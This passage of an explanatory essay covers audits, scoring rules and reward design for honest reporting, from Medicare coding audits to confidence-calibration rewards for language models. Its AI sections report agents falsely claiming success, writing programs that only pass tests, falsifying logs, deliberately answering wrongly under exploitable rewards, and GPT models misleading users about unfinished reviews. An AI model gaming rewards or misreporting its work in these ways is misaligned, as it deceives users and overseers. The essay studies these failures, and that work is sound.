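The product on the right is the chance that a false claim passes every check. For example, two checks that each catch 40% of false claims together let through 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them. Su's theorem assumes that the penalty for a caught claim is at least as large as the gain from an undetected one.

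Su's limit doesn't hold, because the share of false claims that pass is different from the share of passing claims that are false. Suppose an agent succeeds at only 10 of 100 tasks, the bonus and penalty are each $100, and a single check catches 40% of false claims. A false claim is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 on average, so the agent does best by claiming success every time. The check catches 36 of the 90 false claims and accepts the other 54, along with the 10 true ones. Of the 64 accepted claims, 84% are false, which exceeds the limit of 60%. If the claims that the check caught are also counted, the gaming rate is 90%.

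If the agent claims success on every task, the correct share of accepted claims that are false is

(1 − q)·m / (q + (1 − q)·m),

where q is the agent's true success rate and m is the chance that a false claim passes. With one check that catches 40%, the share stays below Su's 60% only if the agent succeeds at more than about 29% of its tasks. The limit therefore fails for the weakest agents, whose claims most need checking.

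If the agent responds to incentives, adding a second independent check has a much larger effect than the product of the miss rates suggests. The two checks together catch 64% of false claims, which is above the 50% threshold for a penalty equal to the bonus. False claims now lower the agent's expected reward, so an agent that takes this into account stops making them. An agent that claims success out of habit doesn't stop, and 76% of its accepted claims would still be false.

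Checks that share a blind spot are not independent. Five AI judges that all accept a confident closing message, for example, are little better than one. Suppose five checks each catch 40% of false claims. If they are independent, only about 8% of false claims pass all five. But if 30% of false claims are invisible to every check, perhaps because all five rely on the agent's own description of its work, about 31% pass, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the figure below 30%.

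Su acknowledges that the theorem fails if the agent can influence which check it faces, and recommends that developers report where independence does not hold. Su also advises choosing claims for audit at random, since an agent that can predict the audits can lie about claims that won't be audited.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the solver–auditor model, honesty depends on what the auditor gains from catching a bad answer. A private auditor may lose business by catching one, because a client that receives an unfavourable report can hire another auditor the next year.

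*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required certain plants to hire private firms to measure their pollution. About half the plants in the experiment kept the usual system of choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

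Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

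This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random and measured the pollution themselves. Pollution fell and the reports improved. But the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Reports that somebody else can contradict

Tax cheating is less common than Becker's rule would seem to predict, given that tax authorities audit few people each year and the fines are modest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) suggests why. In an experiment with the researchers, Denmark's tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest.

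In Denmark, employers and banks report most wages and interest directly to the government. Taxpayers failed to declare well under 1% of the income that somebody else had reported, but roughly 40% of the income that nobody else had. Because the great majority of income was reported by somebody else, overall evasion was only about 2%.

The p in Becker's rule is best understood as the chance of getting caught. That chance is close to 100% for a wage the employer has already reported, even if no auditor opens the file, but it may be only a few per cent for cash from private customers.

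The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters warning either that it would certainly audit them or that it would audit half of the recipients. These letters increased self-reported income, as did an audit the year before. Neither affected income that somebody else had reported, where there was little cheating to prevent.

The comparison between types of income is weaker evidence than the experiment with letters, because people who want to cheat may choose work that pays in cash. But it is consistent with customer-service tests in which AI agents made far fewer false claims when the simulated customer could inspect the system.

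### Medicare's audits of insurers

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, checks the diagnoses private insurers report through *risk adjustment data validation*, or RADV. It selects some of an insurer's members and asks the insurer for medical records that support the diagnoses CMS paid for. The insurer can submit up to two records per condition, and one valid record is enough, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes*.

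The effect of an audit depends mainly on whether CMS can apply the results to members outside the sample, which is called *extrapolation*. Suppose CMS audits a sample of 200 members from a group of 10,000 and finds unsupported payments averaging $500 per member. The insurer returns $100,000 without extrapolation and about $5 million with it.

Even full extrapolation recovers only the overpayment, so by Becker's rule it would deter an insurer with nothing else to lose only if the insurer expected an audit every time. A separate law, the False Claims Act, lets the government recover three times its losses. This adds a fine of twice the gain to the repayment and lowers the chance of an audit needed for deterrence to one third. But the government must then prove that the insurer knew the claims were false or was reckless about it, which is much harder than finding a diagnosis without a record.

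In 2023 CMS issued a rule that let it extrapolate audit results from a sample to a whole plan. The rule also removed the *fee-for-service adjuster*, an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own data, according to *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* (Becker's). The law firm WilmerHale writes in *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) that CMS applied the change to audits going back to payment year 2018.

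The insurers have a reasonable case for the allowance. Suppose people who really have an illness cost an extra $2,000 a year, but 10% of the people with that diagnosis in traditional Medicare don't have it. CMS calculates its payment from that data, so it pays $1,800 per diagnosis. An insurer with 90 true and 10 false diagnoses receives $180,000, which is what its 90 ill members cost. If an audit removes the 10 false diagnoses, the insurer receives only $162,000 and is $18,000 short. However, an insurer with a higher error rate than traditional Medicare would still be overpaid without an audit.

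CMS had earlier relied on a study to show that the allowance was unnecessary. According to WilmerHale, CMS abandoned the study after insurers submitted analyses of its flaws, and argued instead that the law requires equivalence with traditional Medicare only when CMS sets the payment formula, not when it audits.

On September 25, 2025, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) explains that he struck it down because of how CMS had adopted it and did not decide whether its substance was sound. The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* notes that the audit method at stake could let the government recover billions of dollars.

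CMS used to audit a relatively small selection of insurers' contracts, but in 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract for every year from 2020. Mintz (2025), another law firm, questioned whether such audits would be an efficient use of public money if CMS could recover only the overpayments found in the samples. CMS intended to finish the audits for 2020 to 2024 by early 2026, but in January 2026 it announced a slower schedule, with a new round about every three months. Each sample would include between 35 and 200 members.

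In its guidance for payment year 2020, CMS gave insurers until August 28, 2026 to submit their records and said it had not decided whether to extrapolate (summarised in Crowell & Moring, *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions*, 2026). CMS chooses from the quarter of members whose scores its models predict are most likely to fall in an audit. This finds more errors per record, but the results can't be applied to members outside that quarter.

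Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes CMS as working through its backlog while still defending its basic audit method against legal challenges. An insurer deciding in 2026 how carefully to check its codes therefore knows that an audit is likely and may come six years later, but not whether it will have to pay for a false code outside the sample.

The sums recovered so far are small. Mintz's *Medicare Advantage Under The Microscope* reports that the federal inspector general, who runs separate audits of insurers' diagnoses, identified $13.6 million in overpayments during one reporting period in 2025. MedPAC estimates the extra cost of coding at $22 billion for 2026. That figure includes true diagnoses, but the gap is still far too wide for audits on this scale to remove much of the incentive.

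### Outside audits of AI developers

Legislators have also begun to consider independent audits of AI developers, as in Illinois' SB 315. An outside auditor could check a developer's claims about its models' honesty, its safety tests and its published scores.

However, the developer usually controls the evidence, so the auditor would need access to unpublished test results and the original logs as well as what the developer chooses to hand over.

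Gujarat's experience is a warning against letting developers choose and pay their auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, so losing one client could cost an auditor a large part of its income. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into, though it would need enough qualified auditors who don't already work for the companies. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research on the market for AI audits that identifies a declining incentive for auditors to stay vigilant.

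A regulator can test directly whether an auditor is vigilant. Agarwal and colleagues describe work by the economist David Rahman showing that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation for it to find. In an AI audit, the regulator and the developer could agree to hide a known defect in the material and see whether the auditor reports it. OverclaimBench similarly planted defects in the files that agents had to review. If the auditor finds seven of ten planted defects, the regulator can estimate what share of real defects the auditor misses, provided the real ones are no harder to find.

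## Making the reward depend less on the report

Audits make a false report riskier. A principal can also change the reward so that a false report earns less even if it goes undetected. In the lying-cost formula r = y + w/k, audits and fines raise k, while changing the reward this way lowers w, the pay for each reported point. Medicare has tried several such changes to how it pays insurers based on diagnosis codes.

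### Dropping the inputs that are easiest to inflate

The most direct change is to stop paying for certain entries. CMS did this with V28, the 28th version of its risk model, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026. According to Correa and Patil, V28 reclassified some of the most commonly coded diagnoses, which had raised payments without a matching increase in care. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives protein-calorie malnutrition and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) as examples of diagnoses that no longer count.

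V28 also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so an insurer gains nothing extra by recording a member's diabetes as complicated. It still gains about $1,757 from recording diabetes at all.

The change seems to have had a large effect. MedPAC had estimated that intensive coding raised private plans' risk scores by 17% in 2022 and 2023, before any deduction. Both MedPAC and CMS calculated that V28 would lower coding intensity by about 8%, according to Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026), a letter from a philanthropy that wants lower payments to insurers. Correa and Patil add that the reduction was largest for the insurers that had coded most intensively.

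Dropping a diagnosis also removes the payment for people who really have it. Zapzalka and colleagues estimated that 16.5% of malnutrition diagnoses among people who had switched to private plans were false. Suppose malnutrition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly costs and insurers report 1,000 cases, of which 165 are false. Paying for every case would overpay insurers by about $0.5 million, while paying for none would underpay them by about $2.5 million. The rest of the formula makes up some of the underpayment, because many malnourished people have other illnesses that still count. But insurers now have more reason to avoid malnourished members, and they can search instead for diagnoses that V28 still pays for.

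In January 2026, CMS then proposed to ignore diagnoses from *unlinked* chart reviews, in which the insurer doesn't identify the visit that a diagnosis came from. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) explains that insurers had submitted 88.8 million unlinked reviews in 2023. CMS could not match about 85% of them to any recorded visit, even when a match required only the same patient, the same billing provider and a date within three days.

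Most of the people and organisations that commented opposed a complete exclusion. Some argued that a chronic illness may not lead to a billed visit every year, and others that technical problems can prevent an insurer from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit. CMS replied that insurers must already submit a record of every service, including services that nobody bills for. It did accept that an insurer may struggle to link diagnoses to visits that took place under a previous insurer, and it made an exception for those members in the final policy, published on April 6, 2026:

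| | Proposed in January | Final in April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews | Exclude all of them | Exclude them unless the member has just switched from another company's Medicare Advantage plan |
| Risk model | New weights, based on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending | V28's existing weights, based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending |
| Estimated effect of the exclusion | −1.53% | −1.53% |

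The two estimates match by coincidence. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a fact sheet, explains that the first assumed the new weights, while the second assumes the old weights and the exception. With the old weights and no exception, the effect would have been −1.78%, so the exception gives insurers back about a quarter of a percentage point. Correa and Patil's estimate of $7.12 billion in savings for 2027 applies to the proposal.

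The actual savings may be smaller, because linked chart reviews still count. CMS believes insurers should have linked most of the unlinked reviews to a visit or submitted them as visits, and insurers have until at least January 31, 2028 to submit data for the 2027 payments. An insurer could use that time to find a visit for each diagnosis. Diagnoses from home health assessments also still count, although Arnold Ventures urged CMS to exclude them. CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5% in 2027, more than the exclusion lowers them.

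### Deflating every report equally

A principal can leave the inputs unchanged and reduce every score by the same percentage. CMS kept Medicare's deduction for coding intensity at 5.9%, the legal minimum, for 2027.

Suppose that four insurers have equally ill members with a true average risk score of 1, and that the base payment is $12,000. They differ only in how intensively they code:

| Coding above traditional Medicare | Score after the 5.9% deduction | Error in yearly payment per member |
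|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.941 | −$708 |
| 6.3% | 1.000 | $0 |
| 10.3% (MedPAC's average for 2026) | 1.038 | +$455 |
| 20% | 1.129 | +$1,550 |

The deduction is right only for an insurer that codes 6.3% more intensively than traditional Medicare. An insurer that codes like traditional Medicare loses $708 per member, so it has a reason to code more intensively to break even. CMS could remove the average overpayment by deducting 9.3%, but the first insurer would then lose $1,116 per member and the last would still gain $1,061.

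A flat deduction also barely changes the reward for adding a code. The obesity diagnosis that earned Mr Smith's insurer $1,968 would have earned $2,092 without the deduction. Insurers' later behaviour is consistent with this. The 5.9% deduction took full effect in 2018, and MedPAC estimated that coding still raised payments by 4% that year and the next. In 2022 and 2023 the figure was about 10%, according to Correa and Patil.

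A flat deduction has the advantage of preserving all the information about individual patients. The formula still pays more for a member with heart failure than for a healthy one, and nobody has to decide which diagnoses are suspect.

Arnold Ventures proposes sorting plans into tiers by coding intensity and taking the largest deduction from the top tier. This would be fairer to plans that code modestly, but it would create a threshold. If CMS deducted 5% from plans with a coding intensity below 10% and 12% from the rest, a plan at 9.9% would keep a score of 1.044, while a plan at 10% would fall to 0.968. The second plan would need a coding intensity of about 18.6% to match the first plan's score. Many plans would probably aim to stay just below 10%. CMS would also have to measure each plan's coding intensity, and a plan with unusually ill members could look like one that codes aggressively.

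### Giving less weight to what parties can manipulate

A principal can give a report partial weight when setting the reward, instead of relying on it fully or ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik show why the best weight is lower than the data seem to justify.

Suppose a principal wants to estimate a party's true outcome y from its report r, and will base the party's reward on the estimate. It uses the estimate βr plus a constant, where β is the weight on the report. Parties gain more from inflation when β is higher, so each one reports

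r = y + βg,

where g is its gaming ability, the 1/k of the lying-cost formula. In a simple case, y and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the constant removes the average error, the average squared error of the estimate is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part is the error from underweighting true differences. The second comes from unequal gaming, and it grows quickly as the weight rises because parties inflate more and each inflated point counts for more.

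| Weight on the report (β) | Error from ignoring true differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A naive principal sets the weight at 1, because reports match outcomes perfectly when nothing depends on them. Once parties respond, that weight works no better than ignoring the reports. If the principal then re-estimates the weight from the latest reports, it gets 0.5. The parties inflate less in response, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The one after that is 0.61, and the estimates eventually settle at about 0.68.

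A weight of 0.68 fits the data it produces, but total error is lower at 0.59 because a small reduction from 0.68 barely worsens the fit and immediately reduces gaming. Keeping to 0.59 is difficult. Parties inflate less at that weight, so their reports are more informative, and a fresh analysis would give a weight of 0.74. If the principal adopts that weight, inflation rises again and the reports get worse. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend committing in advance to underuse the data.

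The principal also needs enough market power to keep to such a policy. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to competitors, whereas Medicare sets the formula for every insurer in the programme. The result can also reverse if the principal values gaming ability itself, as a college might if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests.

Underweighting causes problems in health care too, because it gives insurers a reason to avoid sick members. If a member's illness adds $10,000 to the cost of care and the formula pays for only 59% of that, the insurer loses $4,100.

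Kaur and colleagues extend the problem to a formula with many inputs. They study what a regulator can do when it can't redesign its formula and has only two options: leaving inputs out, and shrinking the weights on those that remain. For the shrinking they use *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

average squared error + λ · (sum of the squared weights).

A larger λ pulls all the weights towards zero. In the simplest version of the model, an organisation inflates input j by θ_j·h_j, where θ_j is the input's weight and h_j measures how easy the input is to manipulate. The false entries raise the payment by θ_j²·h_j. Halving a weight therefore cuts the false payment by three quarters but the payment for a true diagnosis by only half, so it can be better to shrink an input's weight than to drop the input.

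The paper's main conclusion is that regulators shouldn't drop inputs just because they are easy to manipulate. An input is worth keeping if it predicts costs well and is about as easy to manipulate as the others, since a single λ can then shrink them all by a suitable amount. If one input is much easier to inflate than the others, the regulator may do better to drop it, especially when another input carries nearly the same information. Auditing the inputs that are easiest to inflate can help by making them harder to inflate.

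Kaur and colleagues tried this on simulated Medicare data for 5,000 people. The starting diagnoses came from software based on a national health survey, in which people had no financial reason to exaggerate. Only 30 of V28's 115 categories appeared in the data. The researchers generated people's costs from V28's published weights and matched the upcoding to earlier estimates of which diagnoses private plans inflate most. One policy proposal would drop the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to coding intensity, and six of those groups appeared in the data.

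Their method kept 25 of the 30 categories, including all six suspect groups. After the simulated upcoding, its squared error was about 40% lower than that of ridge regression on all 30 categories, and it also beat dropping the suspect groups. Keeping 20 categories gave the lowest error, but the difference was tiny.

These results all come from simulated behaviour, and the simulation assumes that every insurer finds upcoding equally easy. If the regulator knows how easy it is, it could subtract the resulting increase, which is the same for every report. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that no other method could then do better. The 40% improvement is over a formula without such a deduction, but Medicare already applies one.

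Shrinking the weight is more useful when the regulator is unsure how easy manipulation is. In one of the paper's examples, a single input has a true weight of 1 and an ease of manipulation somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5. If the regulator keeps the full weight and subtracts the midpoint, 1.5, the extra squared error can reach 1. Halving the weight and subtracting nothing limits it to 0.64. The paper leaves differences between insurers for later work, although they are large in MedPAC's data.

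### Replacing the report with an independent measurement

The most thorough change is to measure the outcome without relying on the people being judged by it. China did this with air pollution. Local officials had reported pollution levels to the central government, which judged them partly by those levels. In a programme that began in 2014, the government introduced automatic monitoring.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after each switch to automated monitoring, using data from 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Because the cities automated on different days, a change in the weather or the economy is unlikely to explain the jump.

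The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. Underreporting was widespread, with positive estimates in more than 70% of the cities and statistically significant ones in 33. In the working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found that it was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. A single national correction would therefore still have understated pollution in the dirtiest cities.

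People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the earlier figures had led them to underestimate the danger. Some of the jump in readings may not be due to manipulation, because new instruments could give higher readings for technical reasons. Automation also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating, since an official could still clean the air around a sensor without cleaning the air in the rest of the city.

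No instrument can measure a person's overall health in this way, but Medicare could ask patients instead of insurers. Their answers would still be self-reports, but patients aren't paid for being ill. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, combined existing survey answers with a smaller set of diagnoses and found that the mixed score would weaken insurers' incentive to add codes and modestly reduce their incentive to attract healthier members.

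Surveys lose precision because they reach only some members. McWilliams and colleagues describe sampling error and nonresponse as difficult but not prohibitive problems. For example, if the standard deviation of members' expected costs equals the average cost, a survey of 400 members estimates a plan's average risk with a standard error of 5%, nearly as large as Medicare's whole coding deduction. An insurer might also encourage its sickest members to respond.

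Medicare could also use prescription records, but Arnold Ventures warns that this might give insurers a reason to overprescribe. Overprescribing could be worse than upcoding with false diagnosis codes, because unnecessary drugs can harm patients as well as cost money.

### What this means for AI agents

A developer can apply the same choices to an AI agent's closing message. A flat discount works no better here than it does for insurers, because if two agents do equal work, the one that exaggerates more still scores higher.

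Ignoring the message and checking the work is more promising, and an agent's work often leaves evidence that a patient's illness does not:

| What the grader checks | Example | How an agent could still game it |
|---|---|---|
| The final state of the environment | Whether the refund is in the company's database | Issue the refund against company rules, or damage records that the grader doesn't check |
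| Tests that the agent can't edit | Whether a finished program passes hidden tests | Write a program that handles the tested cases and fails on others |
| A log that the agent can't edit | Which files the agent opened | Open every file without examining it |

Wen and colleagues' model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. METR found falsified records, which show that a log needs to be protected from the agent whose actions it records.

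A final-state check is usually the best of the three, because it is closest to what the user wants. A log records effort, which can be a poor guide to results. Developers can also combine the two, for example by using the final state to check that a refund arrived and the log to check that the agent followed the rules.

Programs can't check the results of much of the work people want from agents. A test can show in seconds whether a bug is gone, but an expert might need five hours to judge a long review of scientific research. At that rate, grading 10,000 reviews for training would take 50,000 hours. The developer would probably use a quicker judge that relies on the agent's own summary, which would make the self-report part of the reward again. The judge could still check a few claims independently, such as whether the cited papers exist, but an agent could learn to get those details right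 and neglect the argument.

Even a perfect check of the outcome doesn't teach an agent to describe its work accurately. In the earlier GRPO example, all eight attempts failed and three ended with a false claim of success. A grader that checks the final state gives all eight 0 points, so training no longer favours the three false claims, but it doesn't favour the five honest admissions either.

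## Rewarding accurate reports

The principal has to score each report by comparing it with the outcome, so that an honest admission of failure earns a higher reward than a false claim of success.

For example, an agent could end each task by stating the probability that it succeeded, and the grader could deduct more points the further this was from the actual outcome. In the earlier group of eight failed attempts, suppose the agent loses 1 point for each of the three false claims, which it makes with 100% confidence, and nothing for admitting failure. The group's average score is then −0.375, so training favours the five admissions.

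### Why the true probability scores best

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One of the oldest is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If q is the stated probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

−(q − o)².

Many authors leave out the minus sign and treat a lower score as better.

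Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 0.6. If it states 0.6, it loses 0.4² = 0.16 points when it succeeds and 0.6² = 0.36 when it fails, so its expected score is

−(0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = −0.24.

If it states 1, it loses nothing when it succeeds and a full point when it fails, for an expected score of −0.40. In general, when the true chance is p, the expected score is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

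The agent's statement affects only the first part, which is best when q = p.

Other rewards for the same agent give different incentives:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Minus the distance from the outcome | Stated probability as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.48 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | −0.44 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 1 |

If the reward equals the stated probability of success, the best answer is always 1, as in Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment. Deducting the distance between the stated probability and the outcome still makes 1 the best answer whenever success is more likely than failure. Squaring the distance prevents this by penalizing large errors disproportionately.

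The Brier score works like the lying cost in the formula r = y + w/k, with k equal to 2. The scoring rule imposes this cost, so it doesn't depend on the agent's conscience or the law. But the agent will still inflate its report if it also gains from sounding confident. If it earns an extra b times its stated probability, perhaps because users prefer confident agents, then an agent with probability p of success does best by reporting p + b/2. With b = 0.2, an agent with a 60% chance of success does best by stating 70%.

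### Rewarding correct answers as well

The Brier score alone is a poor reward for a model that also chooses its answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.24 if it gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score of 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The reward is

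R = o − (q − o)²,

where o is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Their theorem says that this reward favours both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so stating the true probability is still best. A model that does so expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer is worth more the more likely it is to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.36, one with a 30% chance is worth 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one is worth 0.

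The same approach can fail with another proper scoring rule, the *log score*, which gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's reported confidence. If the model also earns a point for being correct, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of about −0.07 when the model reports that confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence close to 0 scores almost 0, so the model does better by getting the question wrong.

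The log score causes this problem because its penalty has no limit. A correct answer given with a confidence of 0.001 loses about 6.9 points, and the loss keeps growing as the confidence approaches 0. With 5 points for a correct answer, a deliberate error has a higher expected score only if the model's best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right, but no finite reward removes the problem completely.

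### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence.

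They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, with more weight on bands that contained more answers. They also tested the models on six sets of unfamiliar questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Unfamiliar questions: calibration error |
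|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it did much better than training for correctness alone, but the trained model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. That model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. The second model gave much of the same improvement, though running two models takes more compute.

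The reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. However, the correctness-only model never had to state its confidence during training. A control model that stated its confidence without being scored on it would have better isolated the effect of the scoring rule.

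Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust. Its average squared error would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21, so its stated confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much.

### Which confidence rewards models can exploit

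Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards encourage deliberate errors. They write the reward for a correct answer with confidence c as f(c) and the reward for a wrong one as g(c). Honest confidence can be best only if

c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0,

so that a small change from the true probability brings no gain on average. When this holds, an honest model's expected reward changes with its chance of being right at the rate f(c) − g(c). If greater confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one, this difference is smallest when c is close to 0.

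A designer can therefore test a reward by checking whether, at a confidence close to 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. If the Brier term counts double, a correct answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails even though its penalties are limited.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and compared its accuracy on easy and hard questions from a modified version of HotpotQA:

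| Reward | Passes the test? | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | No | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | No | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With double Brier, an honest answer has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right, so the reward is negative when p is below 50%. The model should therefore give up mainly on hard questions, and its accuracy fell proportionally more on those. Some models trained with exploitable rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is an honest report, but the user loses the answers the model could have got right.

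A model won't necessarily exploit a reward that fails the test. On one set of mathematics problems, double Brier barely changed accuracy, even on the hardest third or so of questions the model could solve. On another set, accuracy fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty. A developer who tried the reward only on the first set would have missed the problem.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that passed, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, reduced accuracy on the easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%. The theory describes what a model gains from its answers, but training can still go wrong for other reasons.

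Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz described by Kalai and colleagues. The quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while answering with a 60% chance gives −0.6.

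A principal could use this quiz for an agent that must report either success or failure. The threshold should depend on how much harm a false report of success would cause. RLCR's reward is equivalent to averaging the quiz over all thresholds, with more weight on low ones, so the agent must state a probability instead of just claiming success or failure.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

If a developer gives an agent a task that it can't complete, any claim of success is false, so the developer doesn't need to check whether the agent succeeded.

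OpenAI used this approach to train the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to the model's system card, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools, made them return errors, or removed something the model needed, such as the image a question was about.

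The new model gave fewer deceptive responses than OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

In conversations representative of real use, an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of its flags were correct.

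The two models differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. The tests also resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader public test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. GPT-5 often failed to report the broken file reader in Guo and colleagues' tests.

OpenAI continued to test later models for the deceptive behaviours discussed in the GPT-5 system card. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added tests for two more behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Training against known forms of deception may therefore leave others in place.

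The GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in 2026 still often gave false reports. When Smyth and colleagues tested agents on file reviews, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete. They misled the user in 205 of these (93.6%) and disclosed the gap in the other 14.

This result shows that the problem persists, but not what the training on impossible tasks changed. The short description of training in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't mention such tasks, and Smyth and colleagues had no models trained without them to compare. The file reviews also differ from impossible tasks because nothing prevented the agents from finishing them, and a model could learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it stopped early.

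Training also needs to balance impossible tasks with possible ones. If admitting failure earned as much reward as completing a task, a model could give up on everything. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues' solver declined nearly every problem when declining earned it a small reward.

### Giving the agent a place to report failure

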